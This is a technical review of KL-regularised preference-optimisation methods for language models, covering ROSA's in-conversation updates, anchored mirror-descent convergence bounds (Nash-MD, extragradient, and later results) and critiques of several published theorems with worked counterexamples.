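ROSA's objective measures the KL penalty from the previous turn's policy. It therefore does not follow that the penalty anchors the adapted policy to the pretrained model and prevents unconstrained drift, as Wei and colleagues state. Still, the drift they measured was small. After ten consecutive updates on unsolved mathematics problems, a small model had an average KL divergence of only 0.001 from its original version, and its score on a general-knowledge test was almost unchanged (51.4% against 51.0%). ROSA changes only about 0.002% of the parameters and discards the changes after each problem, and these design choices are a more plausible safeguard than the penalty.

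### Counting evidence more than once

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues for the Bayesian reading of the closed-form solution, which helps to separate useful accumulation from harmful drift. In this reading, the optimal policy is the posterior, which is the prior (the original model) updated on the evidence that the reward provides. With a moving reference, each turn's posterior becomes the next turn's prior, as is standard in Bayesian statistics when combining successive pieces of evidence.

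The procedure is sound when each turn brings new evidence. A user who rejects W₁ and then W₂ has supplied two separate facts, and the policy should reflect both. When a developer reuses the same reward model in every round of training, later rounds add no new facts about what people want. But because the reference moves to the latest policy each round, each update multiplies in the same evidence again. After K rounds, the policy is what it would be if K independent sets of judgements had all agreed, even where the original judgements were wrong.

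As K grows, the influence of the prior fades and the policy approaches the one that maximises reward without a KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that this policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With a fixed reference, every round starts again from the original prior, so the same reward counts only once.

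## How fast is convergence when updates stay anchored to a fixed reference policy?

With a fixed reference and an unchanged reward, one exact update takes the policy to the reweighted target, and it stays there. Convergence can take more than one update when the scores depend on the policy. In the preference game, a response's score is its chance of beating an opponent's response, and the opponent is some version of the model in training. Every update therefore changes the scores for the next one, and the best reply to one opponent can be a poor reply to the next. Algorithms for this game take small steps and recompute the scores after each.

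### Mirror descent with an anchor

Most of these algorithms are forms of mirror descent, which moves the policy towards higher-scoring responses while penalising its KL divergence from the current policy. The anchored form adds a second penalty, for divergence from the fixed reference. Let A_t(y) be the advantage of response y at step t, meaning its score minus the current policy's average score. The next policy maximises

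η E_π[A_t] − ηβ D(π‖π_ref) − (1 − ηβ) D(π‖π_t),

where the step size η sets the weight of the new scores and ηβ is at most 1. The solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · exp(η A_t(y)).

Each step blends the current policy with the reference, giving the reference a share of ηβ, and then reweights the blend by the advantages.

If the scores never change and the policy starts from the reference, the policy after t blended steps is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(c_t r(y)/β), where c_t = 1 − (1 − ηβ)^t. c_t rises towards 1 without passing it. In Dymetman's toy case with β = 1 and η = 0.5, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 62%, 68% and 71% over the first three steps, and approaches the reweighted target's 73%. Repeated updates with a moving reference went past that target to 99.3%.

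### The contraction recursion

Write D_t for D(π*‖π_t), where π* is now the equilibrium of the regularised game. The convergence proofs establish an inequality of the form

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ) D_t + 2η²G,

where G is an upper bound on the squared size of the scores. The derivation is shortest for Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues. Let m_t be the blend of π_t and π_ref. Nash-MD reweights m_t and also uses it as the opponent, so the score of y is P(y preferred to m_t).

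Blending comes first. Because m_t averages the logarithms of two policies, its divergence from the target satisfies

D(π*‖m_t) ≤ (1 − ηβ) D_t + ηβ [ D(π*‖π_ref) − D(m_t‖π_ref) ].

Reweighting then changes the divergence by log E_m[exp(η·score)] − η E_π*[score], which is the formula for a single piece of feedback with 1/η in place of β. The average score under m_t is 1/2, because any policy beats itself half the time. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma puts the logarithm at no more than η/2 + η²/8. Adding the two steps gives

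D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ) D_t + η²/8 + η [ 1/2 − P(π* preferred to m_t) + β D(π*‖π_ref) − β D(m_t‖π_ref) ].

The last bracket is the amount by which π* falls short of a draw against m_t in the regularised game. No policy beats the equilibrium in that game, so the bracket is never positive and can be dropped, which leaves the recursion. Munos and colleagues state it with the looser term 2η², which corresponds to G = 1.

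The factor 1 − ηβ comes entirely from the anchor. If β were 0, the factor would equal 1 and the inequality would no longer guarantee that the divergence shrinks, so the policy may cycle around the equilibrium. The term 2η²G accounts for the error from taking a step of finite size with scores computed before the step.

### Decreasing and constant steps

Suppose the step size shrinks as η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)). The contraction factor is then t/(t + 2), and induction on the recursion gives

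D_T ≤ 8G / (β²(T + 1)).

With a constant step, the recursion gives instead

D_T ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T D₀ + 2ηG/β.

The first term decays geometrically and the second is a floor. A smaller step lowers the floor but slows the decay.

The table applies both bounds with β = 0.1 and G = 1. It starts from a divergence of 5 because the equilibrium's divergence from the reference is at most 1/(2β), which equals 5 here.

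| Updates | Decreasing step | Constant step, η = 0.05 | Constant step, η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 40,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With the decreasing step, it takes about 40,000 updates to guarantee a divergence of 0.02, which keeps every response within ten percentage points of its target probability. After 100 updates, the bound on the divergence is still worse than the starting value. These figures are pessimistic. With η²/8 in place of 2η², the same guarantee takes 2,500 updates. In both cases the number of updates grows as 1/β², so a tenfold weaker anchor requires a hundred times as many.

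### Nash-MD and the current policy

Munos and colleagues proved the bound for the decreasing step, which applies to the current policy. Older results on mirror descent in games bound the average regret at a rate of 1/√T, so they guarantee only that the average of all policies so far approaches an equilibrium, while the current policy may keep oscillating around it.

This difference matters in practice for language models, because using the average policy would require a developer to store every past model and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the models' parameters instead doesn't generally produce the average of their distributions. A developer who deploys the latest model, or a user who keeps talking to a model as it changes, needs a guarantee about the current policy. Nash-MD requires only the current model and the reference.

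Munos and colleagues also tried a neural-network version on text summarisation, with another language model as judge. Training worked best when the model's opponent was a mix of itself and the reference, with the reference given a small share. With a share of 0.125, the trained model beat one trained only against itself in 59% of comparisons, and one trained only against the reference in 84%. They present the experiment as an illustration and did not tune the methods for a fair comparison.

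### Comparing whole conversations

In a conversation, the quality of a reply often depends on what comes later. A clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the user has replied to it. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) therefore let the judge compare two finished conversations that began from the same context. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), applies the anchored update to every possible conversation history.

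A reply's score is the probability that the conversation, if the current policy completes it, beats a separate conversation that the same policy conducts from the start. The algorithm subtracts β times the KL penalties expected in the remaining turns. The recursion for single replies extends to conversations for two reasons. First, the divergence between two policies over whole conversations is the expected sum of their divergences at each turn, because the user's reply probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. Second, the advantages at each turn add up to the advantage in the whole game, so improving each turn on its own also improves the conversation.

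For conversations of H turns, the resulting bound is

D_t ≤ 32H/(t + 1) · max( 1/β², H² log²(1/μ_min) ),

where μ_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference gives to any reply in any situation. One factor of H comes from summing over turns. The other two appear when the second term in the maximum is the larger, because the KL penalties in the score accumulate over the remaining turns and the recursion squares the score.

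With long replies, the second term dominates. Suppose the least likely reply had probability 10⁻²³, the earlier figure for a fairly predictable 500-token text. With β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.02 takes about 4.5 million updates for a single turn and 4.5 billion for ten. Real values of μ_min are far smaller. The theorem proves that the method converges, but its rate doesn't indicate how long training should take.

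To test the method, Lang and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue. A teacher model explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution, to a student model without being given the student's preferred way of learning in advance. They generated example conversations with Google's Gemini and used them to fine-tune small T5 models for both roles. Gemini Ultra then supplied the preferences by choosing the conversation with the clearer and more engaging teaching.

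In tests with a smaller judge, MTPO won 60% to 72% of comparisons against the four baselines that learned from judgements of single replies, and 57% against multi-turn RLHF, which fitted a reward model to whole conversations. A variant that uses Nash-MD's blended opponent did better still. With Gemini Ultra as judge, this variant beat multi-turn RLHF in 71% of comparisons for teachers with 770 million parameters and 86% for teachers with 3 billion. It beat the fine-tuned starting models in 91% and 96% of comparisons, respectively.

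Among the baselines, Nash-MD lost to ordinary RLHF when the feedback was on single replies, winning only 37% and 43% of comparisons under the two ways of collecting that feedback. Lang and colleagues suggest that these judgements were inaccurate, and that Nash-MD moved further from the reference towards the equilibrium of those inaccurate preferences.

The experiment supports comparing whole conversations. It does not test the convergence rate, because the trained version takes policy-gradient steps and leaves out the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Also, the student and the judge were both language models.

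### Removing the floor

Nash-MD with a constant step size does have an error floor. It settles where each response's probability reflects its chance of beating the blended policy m_t, whereas at the equilibrium that probability reflects its chance of beating the policy itself. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, simulated small games and found that Nash-MD's error levelled off above zero.

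MTPO uses the current policy as the opponent, so its resting point is exactly the equilibrium. But the policy may fail to reach it if the step size is too large. In the three-way cycle with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.01, any constant step size above about 2.1 drives the policy away from the equilibrium, even when it starts nearby.

The extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues handles this with two steps per update. It takes a trial step against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy, so the scores account for the opponent's movement. With exact updates, the divergence after T updates is at most (1 − ηβ)^T D₀, with no constant error term. Noise in the scores adds such a term but does not slow the decay.

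The geometric guarantee holds only if the step size satisfies η ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. For three responses at β = 0.1, 390 updates guarantee a fall from 5 to 0.02. For 7,000 responses, the same guarantee takes about 770,000 updates, far more than the decreasing step needs. The geometric guarantee is better only below about 360 responses, and a language model can produce vastly more.

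Zhou and colleagues include two related designs in their comparison. Optimistic methods skip the trial step by using the previous round's scores as a forecast, but the one listed has a guarantee only for the average policy. In magnetic preference optimisation, the current policy converges geometrically, with a factor of 1/(1 + ηβ) per update.

In June 2026, Koriyama and Liang, in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, proved a constant-step contraction whose condition does not involve the number of responses. Their algorithm first computes the best regularised reply to the current policy and then takes an anchored step against that reply. The permitted step depends on how much the choice of opponent matters. Let W be the smallest number for which some functions f and g satisfy

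| P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 − f(y) − g(y′) | ≤ W for every pair of responses.

If W is zero, changing the opponent raises or lowers every response's score equally. Such a shift has no effect on the policy, so one exact update without the previous-policy penalty reaches the equilibrium. In the notation used above, the theorem is

D_t ≤ (1 − ηβ)^t D₀, provided 0 < η ≤ β/(W² + β²).

Koriyama and Liang use a different scale, on which the condition is that the step be at most β²/W².

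W is never more than 1/2, and it is 1/6 in the three-way cycle. It can be small even when people have strong preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the best response beats the worst 95% of the time, yet W is 0.05. Earlier work proved geometric convergence for similar algorithms, but used the largest deviation of any win probability from 1/2 in place of W. That deviation is 0.45 in this example. At β = 0.1, using W instead reduces the number of updates that guarantees a fall from 5 to 0.02. The number is 4 with W, compared with 116 with the largest deviation.

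The next table compares the guarantees for the same fall in divergence, again with β = 0.1.

| | Three-way cycle | 7,000 responses, any preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, decreasing step | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Extragradient | 390 | 770,000 |
| Koriyama and Liang | 18 | 141 |

The last two methods compute a set of win probabilities twice per update, which hardly affects the comparison. Computing W for a real set of preferences is difficult, but a developer can always assume W = 1/2, as in the final column. Sampling from the blended policy is harder. Koriyama and Liang know of no general way to make the current policy converge exponentially fast without the previous-policy penalty, which creates the blend. They prove that when W is below β, one can drop this penalty and compute best replies repeatedly.

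### Known preferences and a table of responses

Almost all of these theorems apply to a policy stored as a table, where the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. In a neural network, changing one parameter alters the probabilities of many responses. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient steps on the parameters themselves. It proves geometric convergence, up to an error from the network's limited flexibility, if β is large enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. Below that threshold, the analysis does not rule out instability.

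Their remedy is a proximal-point method, which places a second anchor at an earlier version of the policy and holds it there while gradient steps approximately solve the game. The second anchor then moves to the new solution and the process repeats. The extra penalty stabilises each stage, while the original reference still determines the final target. This removes the threshold on β, but Tiapkin and colleagues still assume a parametrisation in which small gradients imply a nearly optimal policy. Tables of probabilities meet this condition with suitable safeguards, and so do some richer families, but nobody has shown that large language models do.

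An algorithm's implementation can matter more than its theoretical convergence rate. Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with several methods and measured how often each result beat the reference model. Their extragradient method reached 77%. Nash-MD reached 73% when they implemented it with a similar loss function, but only 55% with an existing policy-gradient implementation. This 18-point difference is more than four times the gap between the extragradient method and the better version of Nash-MD. The extragradient theorem also assumes uniform sampling from all possible responses, which for text would produce gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sampled from the current model with extra randomness.

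The other large assumption is that the preference probabilities are known. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that most analyses assume this, although each comparison costs money and gives information only about the responses sampled. They construct a game in which a standard iterative method almost never samples the informative responses. With β = 0.01, there is a 90% probability that the policy is still well short of the equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples.

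Typical training runs are also far shorter than the guarantees require. Nan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds, each approximating one mirror-descent update, with β at 0.0025 or below. For worst-case preferences at β = 0.0025, even the June 2026 bound guarantees a divergence of 0.02 only after about 370,000 exact updates. Koriyama and Liang show that two updates capture most of the effect when W is much smaller than β, but at β = 0.0025 this condition holds only if the choice of opponent shifts relative win probabilities by well under a quarter of a percentage point.

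## What do approximation errors do to the guarantee?

The bounds for ROSA so far assume exact updates, which a real language model cannot make because its parameters affect many responses at once. Wei and colleagues prove a further bound that accounts for the gap between the exact update and the one the model makes.

### From a target probability to a parameter change

After a user rejects a response y₀, Wei and colleagues compute the parameter change Δθ in four steps:

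1. Use the closed-form solution to find the probability π′(y₀) that y₀ would have after an exact update. If y₀ had probability p = 0.5 and β = 1, this is 0.269.
2. Treat the probability of y₀ as a linear function of the parameters, p + g·Δθ, where g is the gradient of π(y₀).
3. Find the Δθ that brings this linear prediction as close as possible to π′(y₀), measured by squared error.
4. Add Δθ to the parameters.

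The third step uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that works with products of matrices and vectors. It never has to store the full matrix, which would have a row and a column for every adjustable parameter. Here the problem is simpler than the solver suggests. There is only one equation, g·Δθ = π′(y₀) − p, and its smallest solution is

Δθ = (π′(y₀) − p) g / ‖g‖².

Conjugate gradient reaches this solution in one iteration if it starts from zero. ROSA therefore moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the probability of y₀ fastest, and the closed-form target determines only how far they move.

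The exact update also multiplies the probability of every other response by 1/Z, but the equation does not include those responses. Their new probabilities depend on which parameters ROSA adjusts. Wei and colleagues offer two options, both at the model's output layer, which turns an internal vector called the hidden state into a score for every token. The first adds a rank-1 adapter to the layer's weights. This adapter can change the token scores in only one pattern, scaled by a number that depends on the hidden state. The second leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the hidden state. Neither option can adjust the probability of one long response while rescaling all the others equally, so some approximation error is unavoidable.

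### The unified bound

For K correct rejections, the bound is

D(π*‖π_K) ≤ D₀ − C Σ p_k + (L/2) Σ ‖Δθ_k‖² + Σ ε_k,

where π_K is now the policy that the changed parameters really produce. The first two terms are the cumulative bound for exact updates. The other two are penalties for curvature and for misfit.

The constant L limits the curvature. Along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones, the gradient of log π(y) may change by at most L times the distance travelled, for every response y that the target uses. The misfit at one turn is

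ε = E_π*[ |π(y) + ∇π(y)·Δθ − π′(y)| / π(y) ].

This is the average difference, relative to the current probability, between the linear prediction for a response and its probability after an exact update. The average is taken under the target policy.

The proof is short. By the definition of L, the logarithm of an acceptable response's probability changes by ∇log π(y)·Δθ, give or take (L/2)‖Δθ‖². The exact update would multiply that probability by 1/Z, so the linear part equals 1/Z − 1 plus the relative misfit for that response. Averaging under the target gives

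change in divergence ≤ −(1/Z − 1) + ε + (L/2)‖Δθ‖².

Since 1/Z − 1 is at least C·p, summing over the turns gives the bound. The smoothness step is common in reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses it to track a policy's divergence from the optimal one, with the same term of half the smoothness constant times the squared parameter change.

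The bound guarantees progress at a turn if

C·p > ε + (L/2)‖Δθ‖².

If the left side exceeds the right by at least γ at every turn, the divergence falls to a level η within (D₀ − η)/γ rejections, rounded up. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments support the method's practical effectiveness but do not establish that the inequality holds at every update. A user could not check the inequality during a conversation, because ε is an average under the unknown target.

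### One rejection with different parameters

The four-answer example shows what the two penalties measure. The wrong answers, W₁ and W₂, start with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the right answers, R₁ and R₂, start with 0.2 and 0.1. The user rejects W₁, and β = 1. The table shows the results of applying ROSA's linearised step to three simple models. In the first, each answer has its own adjustable score. In the other two, a single adjustable score raises or lowers several answers together.

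| | Exact update | Separate scores | W₁ and W₂ share a score | W₁, R₁ and R₂ share a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 0.269 | 0.284 | 0.238 | 0.178 |
| W₂ | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.095 | 0.716 |
| Right answers | 44% | 42% | 67% | 11% |
| Divergence (1.204 before) | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.405 | 2.239 |
| Misfit, ε | | 0.054 | 0.616 | 0.924 |
| Curvature, (L/2)‖Δθ‖² | | 0.157 | 0.297 | 0.667 |
| Bound on the divergence | 0.888 | 1.099 | 1.801 | 2.479 |

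With separate scores, the two penalties add up to 0.211, less than the gain C·p of 0.316. The bound therefore guarantees that the divergence falls by at least 0.105. It actually falls by 0.340, almost as much as with an exact update.

When the two wrong answers share a score, perhaps because they rest on the same misunderstanding, lowering one lowers the other. The divergence falls by 0.80, twice as much as with an exact update. Yet the bound allows it to rise to 1.801, because the misfit term raises the bound for any departure from the exact update, even one that helps.

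The last column shows the harmful case. W₁ might use the right method but contain a small mistake, so a parameter change that suppresses W₁ also suppresses the right answers. Their combined probability falls from 30% to 11%, even though the user was right to reject W₁.

### Why an accurate solver is not enough

All three models in the table solve the equation for Δθ exactly, so the solver's residual is zero. The misfit ε still ranges from 0.054 to 0.924, because the solver fits only the rejected response, which has zero probability under the target, while ε is an average over the responses with positive probability.

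Wei and colleagues state more generally that a small residual makes ε small only if the parameters can represent the desired policy and the equations are well conditioned, meaning that a small error in the equations implies a small error in their solution. This qualifies their claim in the main text that the conjugate gradient solver effectively minimises the fitting error.

For long answers, the residual can be small before the solver's first iteration. This initial residual is proportional to p², which is about 10⁻⁴⁶ for the 500-token text with probability 10⁻²³. A solver that stops once the residual is below a fixed tolerance would therefore leave the parameters unchanged.

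### Improbable answers and the size of the step

The main text also argues that a small p keeps the parameter change small. The proof in the appendix is more careful: p limits the requested change in probability, and that alone does not limit the change in the parameters. The solution for Δθ makes the difference explicit. If s is the length of the gradient of log π(y₀), then

‖Δθ‖ = C(1 − p) / (Z·s).

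As p approaches zero, this approaches C/s even though the guaranteed gain C·p vanishes, because the requested change and the gradient of π(y₀) both shrink in proportion to p.

This makes the bound uninformative for long answers. With β = 1, the guaranteed gain from rejecting the 500-token text is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. Even a curvature penalty of one billionth would exceed that gain by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. ROSA may well help in such cases, but it would have to do so by also making related mistakes less likely, as in the third column of the table, and that effect counts as error in the theorem.

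Raising β makes the curvature penalty negligible relative to the gain but does not reduce the misfit relative to the gain. For large β, the gain C·p and the misfit ε both shrink in proportion to C, while the curvature penalty shrinks in proportion to C². In the harmful case, β = 4 still reduces the combined probability of the right answers from 30% to 26%. The trade-off that Wei and colleagues describe between speed and approximation error therefore holds for the curvature but not for the misfit.

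### Errors that add up and errors that fade

The penalties in the unified bound accumulate. If each update adds an error of 0.01 to the divergence, a hundred updates add 1.0. If each update also shrinks the divergence by a tenth, as in the contraction recursion for anchored updates, earlier errors shrink too, and the total levels off at 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. This contraction makes a modest difference over a ten-turn conversation, reducing the total from 0.10 to 0.065, but over a thousand training steps it reduces the total from 10 to 0.1.

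Much of this difference comes from the reference policy. Because ROSA's reference moves, an error at one turn becomes part of the starting point for the next. Later feedback can correct the error, but the update doesn't do so by itself. The anchored update instead blends the current policy with a fixed reference that contains none of these errors. If the scores stay the same and the reference has a share of 0.1 in each blend, an error in a log probability shrinks by a tenth at each step, and about a third of it remains after ten steps.

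Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove a result of the second kind. They train a model to be helpful while keeping its expected safety score above a threshold. The algorithm adjusts both the policy and a multiplier λ, which sets the weight of the safety requirement. With exact updates, the policy's divergence from the target plus the squared error in λ shrinks geometrically, by a factor ρ below 1 at each step. For a policy with parameters, the bound after t steps has the additional term

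2(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ) · gap,

where the gap reflects the error in a single update and the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response. As t grows, the term approaches 2·gap/(1 − ρ), which is 20 times the gap if ρ = 0.9 and 200 times the gap if ρ = 0.99. The policy reaches a neighbourhood of the target and may stay anywhere inside it. Slow contraction makes the neighbourhood larger, because old errors take longer to fade.

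The bound leaves out two other sources of error. The target in this theorem is the best policy that the parameters can represent, so the bound does not include the gap between that policy and the best one overall. Li and colleagues also define the error in an update as its distance from an exactly computed natural-gradient step. That step equals the exact KL-regularised update for a table of probabilities with one score per response, but only approximates it for a neural network, and the definition leaves out the difference. Larger samples reduce the error included in the bound, but they do not make the network more flexible.

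A different route to contraction works directly with the parameters. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, analyse SAIL, an online alignment method designed for the shift in training data that occurs as a model changes. Its objective is not guaranteed to be strongly concave, meaning shaped like a single rounded hill, so a standard proof of fast convergence does not apply. They add a reverse KL penalty and prove that the new objective J satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

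½‖∇J‖² ≥ μ(J_max − J), for some μ > 0.

Under this condition the gradient can be small only near the maximum, so gradient steps cannot stall at a poor policy. With suitable steps, the shortfall J_max − J shrinks by a fixed proportion each time. If every gradient contains an error of size at most δ, the standard analysis shows that these errors add at most δ²/(2μ) to the bound on the shortfall, however many steps are taken. Wu and colleagues prove the condition only within a bounded region of parameters, so the guarantee holds only if training stays inside that region.

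### When random errors cancel

A moving reference does have one advantage, which concerns errors in the scores. Suppose an algorithm estimates the same reward r at every step, with an error e_k at step k. After K exact updates with a moving reference, the policy is

π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( (K/β) [ r(y) + average of e₁(y), …, e_K(y) ] ).

The policy depends on the average of the errors. If they are independent and centred on zero, the average shrinks as K grows. For example, suppose one response is truly better by 0.1, and each estimate of the difference has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single estimate ranks the two responses correctly 58% of the time, and the average of a hundred estimates does so 98% of the time.

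*Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) proved that KL regularisation has this effect in a more general setting, where an algorithm repeatedly estimates the long-term value of each action. Its bound on the loss in performance grows linearly with the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, while earlier bounds grew with the square of the horizon. According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review, KL regularisation also ensures convergence when the errors are independent and have mean zero, whereas standard approximate dynamic programming does not.

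Independence is a strong assumption for neural networks. An algorithm usually starts each new estimate from the previous network and reuses some of the same data, so successive errors are correlated. *StaQ* (2025) tested the averaging effect in simple environments where the true values can be computed. Even with a reused network, the weighted average of recent errors fell below the latest error as the number of iterations increased, so correlated errors can still partly cancel, at least in small problems.

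Averaging does not reduce an error that repeats in every round, such as the flawed reward that a moving reference amplifies. ROSA's misfit may be closer to this kind of error than to random noise. When a parameter links a mistake to the right answers, each rejection of that mistake also lowers the probability of the right answers.

### The prompt changes as well

Even if the parameter update were perfect, the theorem would still apply to a fixed prompt, while a conversation grows every turn. Wei and colleagues use the symbol x for both.

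The telescoping sum requires the divergence at the end of one turn to equal the divergence at the start of the next. If the prompt changes in between, the same parameters produce a different distribution, and the two values generally differ. A correct version of the bound needs an extra term for every change of prompt:

jump = (divergence on the new prompt) − (divergence on the old prompt), with the parameters held fixed.

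A jump can raise or lower the divergence. In the four-answer example, the exact update lowered it from 1.204 to 0.824. Suppose the target is again the policy restricted to right answers. If the longer prompt makes the model less accurate and the chance of a right answer drops from 44% to 35%, the divergence rises to 1.05, which cancels more than half of the update's gain. If the user's comment helps and the chance rises to 60%, the divergence falls to 0.51, a further drop nearly as large as the update's.

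The one-step theorem is valid at each step if it is applied separately to the prompt the model has just answered, but the model never answers that prompt again. By the next turn, the conversation contains another failed answer and another reply, so the improvement matters only if it transfers to this longer prompt. The wording of the reply has some influence in practice. In one test by Wei and colleagues, changing only the message after a wrong answer moved ROSA's final accuracy between 48.4% and 52.6%.

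### Rewriting the prompt on purpose

ROSA2 rewrites the user's comment as well as updating the parameters, so it optimises the prompt too. Wei and colleagues present two theorems for this combination.

The first theorem claims that if a rewritten prompt reduces the model's divergence from the user's ideal policy, it also strictly reduces the required parameter change, ‖Δθ‖. The proof shows that ‖Δθ‖ is at most a constant times the size of the residual, the difference between the desired policy and the current one. It then argues that the rewritten prompt has a smaller residual and concludes that ‖Δθ‖ is smaller. But a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller value. The proof also treats the constant as the same for both prompts, although it depends on the prompt.

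A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose β = 1 and there are two wrong answers and one right answer, each with its own adjustable score. The user rejects the first wrong answer.

| | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong answer (rejected) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Right answer | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Divergence from the target | 2.30 | 1.39 |
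| Size of the residual | 0.299 | 0.283 |
| Size of the parameter change | 0.713 | 0.755 |

The rewritten prompt reduces both the divergence and the residual, as the proof requires, but the parameter change is larger. ROSA's step depends on the probability of the rejected answer and on how the remaining probability is spread. Neither has a fixed relation to the distance from the user's ideal policy.

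Clearer prompts may still reduce parameter changes in most cases. On mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues measured smaller changes for ROSA2 than for ROSA. This is evidence of a tendency on those problems, but it doesn't establish the strict rule claimed in the theorem.

The second theorem extends the unified bound to

D(π*‖π_T) ≤ D₀ − C Σ π(y_t) + (L̄/2) Σ ( ‖Δx_t‖² + ‖Δθ_t‖² ),

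where Δx is the change that the rewriting makes to the prompt, measured between the numerical vectors that represent its tokens, and L̄ limits the curvature in both the prompt and the parameters. The misfit term ε has disappeared. The proof bounds the whole cost of missing the desired policy by squared step sizes. A step in the wrong direction also has a cost proportional to its length, and ε accounted for that cost in the original theorem.

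The omission matters in the harmful case from the earlier table, where one score controls W₁ and both right answers. Suppose there is no rewriting and the policy depends only on this score. The curvature is then at most 1/4, and the squared-step penalty is 0.667. Even without subtracting any improvement, the theorem would limit the divergence to 1.204 + 0.667 = 1.871. The actual divergence after ROSA's linearised step is 2.239, which exceeds that limit. The original bound, which includes ε, is 2.479, so it still holds.

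To support the second theorem, Wei and colleagues report how three quantities changed over ten turns on mathematics problems with the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter update | 0.0352 | 0.0114 | 0.0021 |
| Prompt update | 0.0018 | 0.0004 | below 0.0001 |
| Policy shift | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.008 |

They read the decline as a sign that the local approximation holds and that the errors decay. Shrinking steps limit the total error, because even errors that never reach zero have a finite sum if each is sufficiently smaller than the last. But the measurements cover only the length of the steps, not the curvature constant or the misfit, and a short step can still go in the wrong direction.

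The second theorem does not close the gap left by the changing prompt either. Δx measures how much the rewriting changes the user's latest message, but the history also grows by the model's entire failed answer, possibly hundreds of tokens, and the bound has no term for this added text.

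## Do experiments with in-conversation updates confirm the theorems?

The theorems concern the distance between the model's policy and what the user would accept, but Wei and colleagues counted solved problems in their main experiments. A program usually checks each answer against the known solution. After each failure, the model receives a stock "wrong answer" message and ROSA updates its parameters. ROSA resets the parameters after the first success or the tenth turn. The baseline is the same model with the same messages and number of turns, but no updates.

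Accuracy here means the share of problems solved by a given turn. It cannot fall from one turn to the next, even if the model never changes, so the evidence for ROSA is the gap between the two curves. A direct test of the theorems would involve asking the model the original question many times after each update and measuring the share of acceptable answers. The negative logarithm of that share is the divergence from the nearest ideal policy. Neither ROSA paper reports this measurement.

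### Results on competition mathematics

On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B solved 25.0% of problems without updates and 50.2% with ROSA. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B rose from 55.8% to 65.8%, close to the 66.2% reached by a version that Wei and colleagues trained in advance on multi-turn conversations. They also gave the small model twenty turns, and the last two rows of the table show what share of the remaining problems it solved in each block of five turns.

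| | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved so far, no updates | 19.4% | 25.0% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Solved so far, ROSA | 25.8% | 50.2% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| Share of remaining problems solved, no updates | | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Share of remaining problems solved, ROSA | | 33% | 14% | 17% |

The problems still unsolved at turn 15 are hard. In five more attempts, the unchanged model solved none of those it had left, while the model with ROSA solved 17%. This is good evidence that the updates change the policy in a useful direction. The timing is odd, though, because Wei and colleagues describe rapid early corrections followed by small refinements, but ROSA's lead grew from 6.4 points at turn 5 to 25.2 at turn 10.

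The baseline and ROSA runs should also be identical until the first update, but the small model's runs were not. Wei and colleagues report the final accuracy and the share of first-turn failures that the model later solved, which together determine the first-turn accuracy. For the small model, this is 9.2% in the baseline run and 2.6% in the ROSA run. For Qwen3-8B, it is 42.6% in both. ROSA's lower starting accuracy cannot explain its gain, but something besides the updates probably differed between the small model's runs.

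### Where the gain comes from

The guaranteed improvement for an exact text of 500 tokens is far too small to notice, so a doubling of accuracy must come from parameter changes that carry over to similar texts. The unified bound treats this effect as error.

Wei and colleagues attribute ROSA's results to its closed-form target. When they instead took an ordinary policy-gradient step on the same single response, the small model reached only 26.2%. But after a rejection, both methods move the parameters in the same direction. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the reference policy, so the ordinary step also lowers the rejected response's probability as fast as possible. Unless the optimiser changed the direction, this experiment mainly compares step sizes.

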